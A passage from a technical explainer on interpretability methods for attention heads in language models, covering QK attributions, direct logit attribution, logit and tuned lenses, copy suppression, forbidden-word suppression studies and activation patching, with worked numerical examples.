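Each term pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. It is large when both features are strong and the head's matrix matches their directions, and it can be negative. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 of these terms, plus about 200 that involve a bias or an error. The researcher sorts them by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest terms.

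As with the logits, the sum is exact only if one treats the layer normalisation scale as fixed. Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions (rotary embeddings), so $W_{QK}$ depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Kamath and colleagues say the method extends to such models.

An attention score often has several independent causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the last token matched a "token after Mary" feature on "Sue". A feature for names of aunts and uncles was also present at both tokens and matched itself. Removing either match would lower the score but might not change which token the head attends to most.

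### Choosing the heads with head loadings

A model has too many heads for a researcher to read the terms for all of them. Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph to help choose heads. Each node in the graph is a feature at some position, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. Their earlier graphs could show that "Sally" at one position raised the logit of "Sally" at the end, but not which heads carried the information or why those heads attended there.

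A head loading is the part of an edge that goes through one head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, it is

$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t\, \left(u_t^\top O_h V_h\, u_s\right) a_h ,$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $a_h$ is the attention weight between the two positions. The part in brackets measures how well the head turns the source feature into the target feature. A head therefore has a large loading only if it attends to the source and also writes something relevant from it. This excludes many heads that attend strongly to "red" for reasons unrelated to the answer.

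The calculation is practical only if each edge crosses a single attention layer, because the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues keep each edge to one layer by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that contributions passing through feedforward blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt on which they measured it.

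### Subtracting one input's terms from the other's

The largest term in a score may say nothing about a preference. If a head looks for colour words, that match will raise the scores of "red" and "blue" equally. To explain why the head favours one of them, one can subtract the terms for input B from those for input A. The query is the same for both, so

$$s_A - s_B = \sum_{i,j} f_i\,\left(g_j^A - g_j^B\right) \frac{u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j}{\sqrt d} \;+\; \text{remaining bias and error terms} .$$

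Subtracting one word's attention score from the other's cancels the key-side bias and any features that are equally strong on both words. The difference equals the log-ratio of the two attention weights, so the subtraction explains all of that log-ratio except the part in the error terms.

The table shows how this might look for a head that attends more to the label's "red" than to the note's "blue". The numbers and features are invented.

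| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Score of "red" | Score of "blue" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to name a colour | Colour word | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| About to state a fact | Stated on a label | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| About to state a fact | Stated in a note | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Question about Anna | Belongs to Anna | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Terms with bias or error | | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
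| **Total** | | **3.0** | **2.0** | **1.0** |

The colour match makes up half the score of "red" but only a tenth of the preference. Nearly all of the preference comes from the label feature. The bias and error terms contribute 0.3, which is large enough that a researcher should report it as unexplained.

According to the table, removing the label feature from the key of "red" should reduce the difference from 1.0 to 0.1, so "red" should get 1.1 times the weight of "blue" instead of 2.7 times. Testing the effect on the model's answer may require changing many heads at once, because later heads can partly compensate for a change to one.

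In a model with rotary embeddings, the cancellation is only approximate because "red" and "blue" are at different distances from the answer position, so a feature that is equally strong on both can still favour one. Repeating the subtraction with the two statements in reverse order shows how much of the preference comes from distance.

### A multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". The older type of graph showed only that the "B" in the options raised the logit of "B", which doesn't explain why the model chose that letter.

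A fairly small group of heads carried this information. Their QK attributions showed a "correct answer" feature on the key side, at the tokens of option B. This feature interacted with the query-side bias, which suggests that these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. It also interacted with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and this strengthened the tendency.

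To test the explanation, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further experiments, they also strengthened these features on the tokens of A or of C. They report that the model's answers confirmed the mechanism. This is better evidence than the attribution alone because it shows that the features affect the choice. The researchers could not explain the first half of the computation, in which the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error terms hid most of the relevant inputs.

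### Two kinds of heads that check a statement

In another prompt, the model had to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", but "No" when the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red". They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Two sets of heads, which the researchers call concordance and discordance heads, compare the words directly. Concordance heads attend from the colour word back to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they clash. In the concordance heads, the match between "yellow" and "banana" features raises the score, while the combination of "red" and "banana" lowers it. The signs are reversed in the discordance heads. When they attend to "banana", the concordance heads produce a feature for plausible properties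 and the discordance heads produce one for contradictory statements. Later layers turn these features into "Yes" or "No".

Kamath and colleagues then changed the query-side input to these heads on the prompt with "yellow", weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when the intervention was moderate. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, though this doesn't show that one head normally decides it.

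Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear clash is enough to reject it. The same heads also seemed to check sums. They distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently using a feature for numbers that are 5 apart.

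The log-ratio of two inputs would not capture the competition in this case, because both sets of heads read the same word, "banana", and the outcome depends on which set attends to it. When a prompt contradicts what the model has learned, it can help to compare the attention different heads give to one position, as well as the attention one head gives to different positions.

### Rivals that the scores leave out

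Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains attention scores, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require knowing why it ignored the others. The negative terms for those positions are available, but the researchers had no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so they had to find inhibitory effects by hand.

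Subtraction solves this problem when both inputs are known. It is less helpful when the important competing input is unknown, because each position in a 4,000-token prompt has 3,999 possible comparisons. It also cannot explain how much total attention the two inputs get.

*HeadVis*, an interactive tool released in May 2026, shows what a head attends to across a large collection of texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens, but it did not remove this limit. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher. They write that any logic based on competition between keys "would be invisible to us" because they had studied only one pair of tokens at a time.

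The tool revealed a head that suppresses inputs through its scores. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Once the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (a mean cosine similarity of −0.47) and was unrelated to the keys of cities elsewhere (0.01). Since the query was neutral toward foreign cities, the head appears to lower the scores of matching cities rather than raise the score of the foreign one. Many texts in the collection did not fit this pattern, so it is only part of what the head does.

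In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues also examined one of the heads that choose a multiple-choice answer. When they ran it on ordinary text, they found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. The head seems to have a broader function, which is to find content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to repeat it. A name based on one kind of prompt can therefore be too narrow.

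### Methods that include the competition

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing the limit. Its method, ACC++, explains the attention weight after the softmax. It splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and measures what every earlier component wrote along each direction. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.

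The method estimates how much each signal contributes to the weight on a chosen token, taking the scores of all rivals into account. It then removes the most important signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals can therefore include query-side signals that mainly lower a rival's score. The method doesn't separate these from signals that raise the chosen token's own score, but one can tell them apart by checking how each signal changes the score of each position.

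*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation of the softmax and identified components and directions separately. On a task with two names, the new version reduced the explanation for Google's Gemma-2 2B from an average of 688 components to 87. The results are still only partly readable. A language model could find a better-than-chance description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method does not trace what caused a feedforward block to write a signal.

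In the task with two names, the names compete for attention. For example, after "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the next word should be "Kelly". Franco and colleagues found that four heads in GPT-2 Small marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head wrote the same feature at the final "to". A later head then attended to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions matched. When the correct name came first, the same later head still attended to it, but relied on more general features of sentence structure. So an explanation of why a head attends to one input and not the other may hold for only one order of the inputs.

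*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to split attention scores without autoencoders, but the researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for. The method compares queries and keys that match in this property with ones that don't, and the difference shows which directions carry it. In one experiment, the prompt assigned nine objects to nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. In some heads of Llama 3.1-8B, attention to the correct box depended partly on the object's place in the list and partly on its name.

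When Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of two boxes' keys that carried the place and the name, most of the attention moved from the correct box to the other one. Swapping only one of these parts moved less attention, and swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The method also measures how much of each score the place and name don't explain. In one example, the place raised the score of one wrong box and the name raised the score of another. These mistakes are easy to overlook in the attention weights because the softmax turns low scores into weights near zero.

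*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the softmax to the features themselves to estimate which key-side feature would get the most attention from a given query-side feature. This can suggest candidates before running any prompts. But the calculation compares all the features in the autoencoder, whereas attention in a real prompt compares tokens, each of which combines many features.

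An explanation found by any method is worth testing on inputs other than the one that suggested it. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions for individual years suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers put each of these years in turn into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

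## Measuring what a head writes for or against each input

Attention weights show which words a head attends to, but not whether its output raises or lowers those words' logits. Direct logit attribution measures this by calculating how much a component's output adds to each logit.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes the output of a single component, such as a head or a feedforward block, and applies the same normalisation and unembedding that the model applies to the final residual stream. In the form used by Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, an output $c$ contributes the following to the logit of token $t$:

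$$\text{contribution}_t(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot c}{\text{rms}(x)} \cdot W_U[t]$$

Here $x$ is the complete residual stream at the answer position after the last layer, and $\text{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of its entries. The vector $\gamma$ holds one learned scaling factor per entry, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_U[t]$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. Some models, including GPT-2, also subtract the mean of the entries, which one can do for each component separately.

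The divisor is computed from the complete stream, not from $c$ alone, so that the contributions add up to the token's logit. Removing a component would change both the divisor and the outputs of later layers, so the contributions describe one run and do not exactly predict what would happen without the component.

A head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so one can split its contribution further. Source position $j$ contributes

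$$\text{contribution}_t(j) = a_j \left( \frac{\gamma \odot (v_j W_O)}{\text{rms}(x)} \cdot W_U[t] \right).$$

The part in brackets is what the position would add if it had all of the head's attention. The attention weight $a_j$ then scales it down. In this invented example, the input with less attention wins:

| Source position | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
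| "red" | 0.6 | +2 on the logit of "red" | +1.2 |
| "blue" | 0.3 | +5 on the logit of "blue" | +1.5 |

The head gives "red" twice as much attention as "blue" but moves the logit difference by 0.3 towards "blue". For the head to move it towards "red", the weight on "red" would have to be more than 2.5 times the weight on "blue", which requires a score difference above 0.92. The current difference is 0.69.

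Each position can affect both logits, which the table leaves out. Suppose the value of "red" raises the logits of colour words in general, and at full weight also adds 1 to the logit of "blue". The position's contribution to the logit difference is then 0.6 × (2 − 1), or 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the head favours "blue" by 0.9. Calculating each position's effect on the difference directly is therefore safest. The contribution to a single logit can also mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

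Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A head can determine the answer by changing what later heads attend to and still have a direct logit attribution near zero.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \text{norm}(x_\ell)\, W_U$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It shows which token the model would predict if it skipped all remaining layers. When competing inputs favor different tokens, such as "red" and "blue", one can compare the two tokens' logits after each layer to see when one overtakes the other.

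The lens divides by the size of the stream at layer $\ell$, whereas direct logit attribution divides by its size after the last layer. If the root mean square is 10 after layer 10 and 50 after the last layer, a vector that contributes 0.2 to the final logit difference contributes 1.0 in the lens at layer 10. A later layer can also shrink the difference in the lens just by adding a large vector unrelated to either colour. The change in the lens from one layer to the next therefore differs from that layer's direct contribution.

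The lens at the last layer must reproduce the model's output, which is simple to check. The first version of Rana's paper failed this check because it normalised the last layer twice. The corrected version reran all the experiments and tests this for every prompt.

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lens shows what information is present in an activation, not what the model uses or will answer. Later layers may overwrite the leading token, and information that matters later may not resemble any token yet.

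The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, and in some models it fails in almost every layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on one passage, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current input token.

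The lens can also favour certain words regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two probability distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A lead for "red" at layer 8 may reflect only this bias. Swapping the colours, as in the conflict prompts, cancels any constant preference for one word.

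### What the tuned lens changes

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \text{norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. Different layers may represent the same information in different directions, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for this. Belrose and colleagues trained these corrections to match the model's final output as closely as possible, without changing the model. Training for all layers took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

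The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and was much less biased. To test whether the tuned lens reads information that the model uses, the researchers removed one direction at a time from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia-410M. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (rank correlation 0.89).

The two lenses can still give very different results for the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in those layers the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens are mostly very common ones, while the logit lens's are mostly outside the 1,000 most common. Nearly the whole vocabulary falls outside that group, so the logit lens result may be close to random. The paper also checked whether training had caused the tuned lens result and concluded that it hadn't.

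Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, it may predict the likely winner from information that the model turns into an answer only in later layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more often than the logit lens does. It could therefore show "red" ahead from an early layer and hide a period in which "blue" was leading. It makes sense to report results from both lenses and to treat any lead that appears in only one as uncertain.

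### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Researchers had noticed heads that lower the logit of the correct answer on narrow tasks, and called them negative heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). GPT-2 Small is a 2019 model with 144 heads, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a description of language models, but it remains one of the most detailed accounts of what a single head does.

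In this mechanism, earlier layers first predict a token that has already appeared in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations more likely, including the correct one, "war".

McDougall and colleagues first looked for this pattern in ordinary web text. They sampled from the 5% of cases where the head most improved the model's predictions. In 80% of the sampled cases, all three steps were present: a token from the text was among the logit lens's top ten predictions, the head gave that token the most or second-most attention, and the token's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

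They then tested the mechanism using only the model's weights. To test the output side, they passed each token in the vocabulary through the first feedforward block and the head's OV circuit. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the".

The test of the head's attention used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a model about to predict that token. The keys came from the token embeddings after the first feedforward block. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

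GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might simply match identical tokens. To test this, the researchers used the embedded form of the tokens for both queries and keys. The match was weaker, which suggests that the head does respond to predictions.

The head often also suppresses related forms of a word. After "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" most. A measurement of how much it suppresses "red" should therefore also include "Red" and the version without a leading space.

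### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To get this number, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's output changed.

At each position, the ablation kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens predicted most strongly to come next. From each of these, it kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. It replaced everything else with its average over many texts. The baseline replaced the head's entire direct effect with its average.

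They compared each altered output with the original using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head averaged out}}} = 0.769 ,$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average over web text. In other words, reducing the head to copy suppression changed the output 23.1% as much as averaging out the whole head did. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the share explained was 88.1%.

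The 76.9% figure applies only to what the head writes, not to where it attends, because the test kept the attention weights that the head had computed. When the researchers recalculated the weights using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61%. The mechanism therefore explains what the head writes better than it explains where the head attends.

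The score also depends on the measure. It was 45%, not 76.9%, with the absolute change in prediction error instead of the KL divergence. L10H7 scored highest among the heads in the last three layers, but the same kind of test also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads. This makes 76.9% less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

### When high attention means suppression

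The two-name task is the clearest example of competing inputs. In this prompt, Mary gives the milk and the next word should be "John". Earlier heads copy "John" to the output, and head L10H7 responds by attending to "John" and lowering the name's logit, though not enough to change the answer.

Direct logit attribution split by source position shows that L10H7's contribution from "John" to the logit of "John" is negative. Attention weights alone would suggest that the head helps to select "John", and comparing them across many prompts would not correct this mistake. The head attends to whichever name earlier layers favour, so its attention would predict the winning name even though its output lowers that name's logit.

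Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, since removing the heads that copy a word leaves L10H7 with less to suppress. When the prompt conflicts with a remembered fact, a head like this could favour the fact just by lowering the logit of the rival word in the prompt.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a variant in small models trained to sort lists. In these models, the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head instead of after it, so its output cannot depend on what the copying head has written.

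In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the two-name task to find the head in each of three Pythia models that contributes most to suppressing the repeated name. They replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit | Loss in logit difference when replaced |
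|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

These heads help the correct answer because they suppress the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one. The head in Pythia-1B has the most negative direct effect, but replacing it changes the logit difference least. The size of a head's direct effect is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the model depends on that head. The table also doesn't show that these heads respond to an earlier prediction, which copy suppression requires.

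Suppression developed later in training than copying. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in only 32% of prompts. Several heads were already copying the repeated name, but L8H9 gave that name less than 1% of its attention and had a direct effect of only −0.03 on the name's logit. By step 3,000, L8H9 gave the name 84.9% of its attention, and the direct effect was −1.34.

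### Forbidden Facts: suppression spread over many components

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied suppression that follows from an instruction. They told Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word, then had it complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The two instructions compete if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida".

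Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than 1,000-fold on average. The researchers kept only facts the model knew and prompts where the odds fell at least 100-fold, so the study covers only successful suppression.

They divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the original embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 feedforward blocks. In the run with the harmless forbidden word, they replaced each component's output in turn with its output from the competing run, kept the others fixed, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer. Like direct logit attribution, this captures only direct effects, but it recalculates the normalisation each time.

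Replacing the 35 most important components together (28 heads and 7 feedforward blocks) lowered the correct answer's score on average as much as replacing all 1,057. The other 1,022 may still be active, since their effects could roughly cancel. In the larger 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, matching the full effect took 36 and 34 components.

The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. These ten heads attended to it more when it was the answer the model would otherwise have given. This resembles copy suppression, and in both cases more attention to a word went with stronger suppression of it.

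But the 28 heads varied a great deal. The most important one, L18H9, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, and its OV circuit strongly suppressed the words it read. L31H27, which ranked twelfth, gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, and its OV circuit was much less suppressive. L19H13 exceeded L31H27 on both measures but wasn't among the 35, so choosing heads by these two measures alone would have included L19H13 and missed L31H27. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head.

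The researchers found that some heads follow crude rules. L27H29 tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. When "floor" was the forbidden word, the model had a 96.3% probability of completing the Golden Gate Bridge statement correctly. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions reduced this to 17.7%. Restoring the outputs of the top three suppressing heads brought it back to 59.9%, and restoring four feedforward blocks as well raised it to 94.3%. The trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers found no version that worked on the largest model, but they had studied its heads less closely.

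### Suppression in newer models

Rana examined both successes and failures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer and an instruction not to use that word. The table covers the 903 prompts where, without the instruction, the model would have given the word with at least 80% probability.

| Measurement | Model avoided the word | Model said the word |
|---|---|---|
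| Average attention to the forbidden word | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Direct contribution of attention, last layer | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Direct contribution of the feedforward block, last layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Attention weights barely distinguish successes from failures, but the outputs do. In the last layer, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit and the feedforward block raises it. The feedforward block accounts for about seven eighths of the gap between successes and failures in that layer. Its contribution may depend on what attention wrote earlier, but direct logit attribution cannot show whether it does.

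The attention figures are also averages over all heads, which could hide a few strong suppressing heads like those in Llama-2. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives an example. When prompts told a model not to mention a concept, average attention to it fell slightly, but one head in layer 14 gave it 0.068 more attention. (The paper's averages don't match the difference it reports, so the size of the overall fall is unclear.)

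A model can also suppress an answer by reducing a head's attention to the words that support it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that ask what is not the capital. "Madrid" isn't in the prompt, so no head can attend to it. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, head L31H13 normally attends to words such as "Spain" and supports the original answer. When the model correctly changed its answer, the head's attention to these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeated the original answer, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

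*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention in the middle layers mainly builds up the new answer and only weakly suppresses the old one. Yoon and colleagues took the cases where Gemma had repeated its answer and removed what the selected heads wrote from words like "Spain". Gemma still repeated its answer in 94.9% of these cases. Doubling the effect of negation on selected neurons in the feedforward blocks reduced this to 58.6%.

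## Changing activations to test which input's path decides the answer

Attention weights and direct logit attribution describe a single run of a model, so they don't show what the answer would have been if a head had attended to the other input or written something else. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention about equally, but only one had a large effect on the predictions when the researchers removed it.

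Researchers can directly test which input's path decides the answer by intervening on activations. They change an activation partway through a run, let the rest of the network continue, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

| Method | What the researcher changes | Question it answers | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces a head's output with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated prompt | Does the answer depend on this head? | For a first search, or without a matching second prompt |
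| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with the one from a matching prompt | Does this activation carry what differs between the two prompts? | With two prompts that differ in one respect |
| Path patching | Changes only what one head passes to one later component | Through which component does the head act? | Once patching has found the important heads |
| Attention knockout | Stops a head from attending to an input | Does the head need to read this input directly? | To test one input's route to the answer position |
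| Attention scaling | Raises or lowers one score or weight by a chosen amount | How sensitive is the answer to the balance between the inputs? | When both inputs have some influence |

### Removing what a head writes

Zero ablation needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, so setting that output to zero can disturb the model in ways unrelated to either input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. *reward-lens* (2026) recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

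Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. The choice of prompts determines what the test removes, because averaging removes what varies across them and keeps what they have in common. If the label always comes first and only the colours vary, for example, the test removes information about which colour the label gives but may keep the information that the label came first.

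Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, usually a random one. The head does produce this output naturally, but the result depends on which prompt it came from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 replacement prompts in *The Hydra Effect* because single replacements gave very different results. Mean or resample ablation is usually the better choice, although the two can give different results for the same heads.

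*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) removes only a head's attention preference between the inputs, by giving equal weight to every position the head can attend to. This leaves the head's OV circuit intact. If the answer stays the same under equal weighting but changes when the head's whole output is removed, the head matters, but its preference for one input probably doesn't.

Ablation identifies heads that the answer depends on but doesn't show what they do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a follow-up test, in which the researcher ablates a head and then restores the original activations at selected positions. Suppose ablation lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0.5, and restoring the activations at the two statements raises it to 1.7. This recovers 80% of the drop, so most of the head's effect on the answer comes from its effect at the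 statements rather than at the answer position.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching takes an activation from a donor prompt and inserts it into a run on a target prompt. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 0.9 when the label said red and the note said blue, and −0.1 when the colours were the other way round. Suppose one head's output from the swapped prompt lowers the difference in the original prompt to 0.5. The head then accounts for this share of the gap:

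$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}} = \frac{0.5-0.9}{-0.1-0.9} = 0.4 .$$

The shares of different heads need not add up to 1, because one head's effect can depend on another's.

Many studies use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted one that lacks the necessary information. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways of patching between them. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore the answer, while noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which of the original activations are necessary for it.

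Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose two heads both carry "red" and either is enough for the answer. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either head restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer and denoising one alone doesn't restore it. In a conflict between two inputs, neither prompt is the clean one, so it makes sense to patch in both directions and report both results.

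In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values, so patching a shared key affects all of them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output just before the matrix $W_O$.

Patching every head separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.983 and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was 0.60. Attribution patching therefore seems good for finding the strongest heads but less reliable for ranking the others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the method can also miss heads that already give nearly all their attention to one position, because a small change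 in score barely changes their attention weights.

### Following a single path

A patched head can affect everything that comes after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures its effect through one later component, such as the query of a particular head. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the target prompt again with the earlier head's output from the donor prompt, and hold every other head at its original output. The feedforward blocks and normalisation work as usual.
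3. Save the query that the later head would have computed in this run.
4. Run the target prompt once more, replace only that query, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing later heads gives a simpler test of the same kind. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied 76 questions on which an answer suggested in the prompt had changed the model's choice. Patching three early heads with their outputs from prompts without the suggestion reversed 17 of these changes. When the researchers also held three later heads at their original, biased outputs, the same patch reversed only one, so almost all of the early heads' effect must pass through the later ones.

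### Editing before or after the softmax

A researcher can edit a head's scores before the softmax or its attention weights afterward. The table shows both kinds of edit for scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Edit | "red" | "blue" | Neutral word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Double the weight of "blue" after the softmax | 0.705 | 0.519 | 0.035 | 1.26 |
| Add ln 2 (0.693) to the score of "blue" | 0.560 | 0.412 | 0.028 | 1 |
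| Set the weight of "red" to zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| Remove "red" before the softmax | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1 |

Doubling the weight of "blue" after the softmax makes the head write more from "blue" and leaves the contribution of "red" unchanged. The weights now sum to 1.26, whereas ordinary softmax weights always sum to 1. Adding ln 2 to the score of "blue" before the softmax also doubles the ratio of its weight to that of "red", but the other words lose the weight that "blue" gains. This edit is therefore the better test of competition within a head. The edit after the softmax is better for isolating what one input contributes.

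*Many Biases, One Circuit* scales attention before the softmax, by adding $\log\lambda$ to the scores of the chosen tokens. For a single token with weight $a$, the new weight is

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{1+(\lambda-1)a} .$$

The extreme case is attention knockout, which *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses to study a model that processes images and text. It sets the chosen scores to the most negative possible value, so the softmax divides the attention among the remaining positions. In the table, removing "red" this way makes the weight of "blue" 3.4 times as large. If the answer changes to "blue", the cause could be the loss of "red" or the extra attention to "blue". Comparing this edit with one that sets the weight of "red" to zero after the softmax separates these causes, because the second edit removes "red" without strengthening "blue".

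With an attention sink that scores 5, removing "red" raises the weight of "blue" only from 0.042 to 0.047, because most of the freed attention goes to the sink. Similarly, when ln 2 is added to the score of "blue", nearly nine tenths of its extra weight comes from the sink and very little from "red". An edit before the softmax therefore tests competition between two inputs only to the extent that they draw attention from each other.

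### Two names in GPT-2 Small

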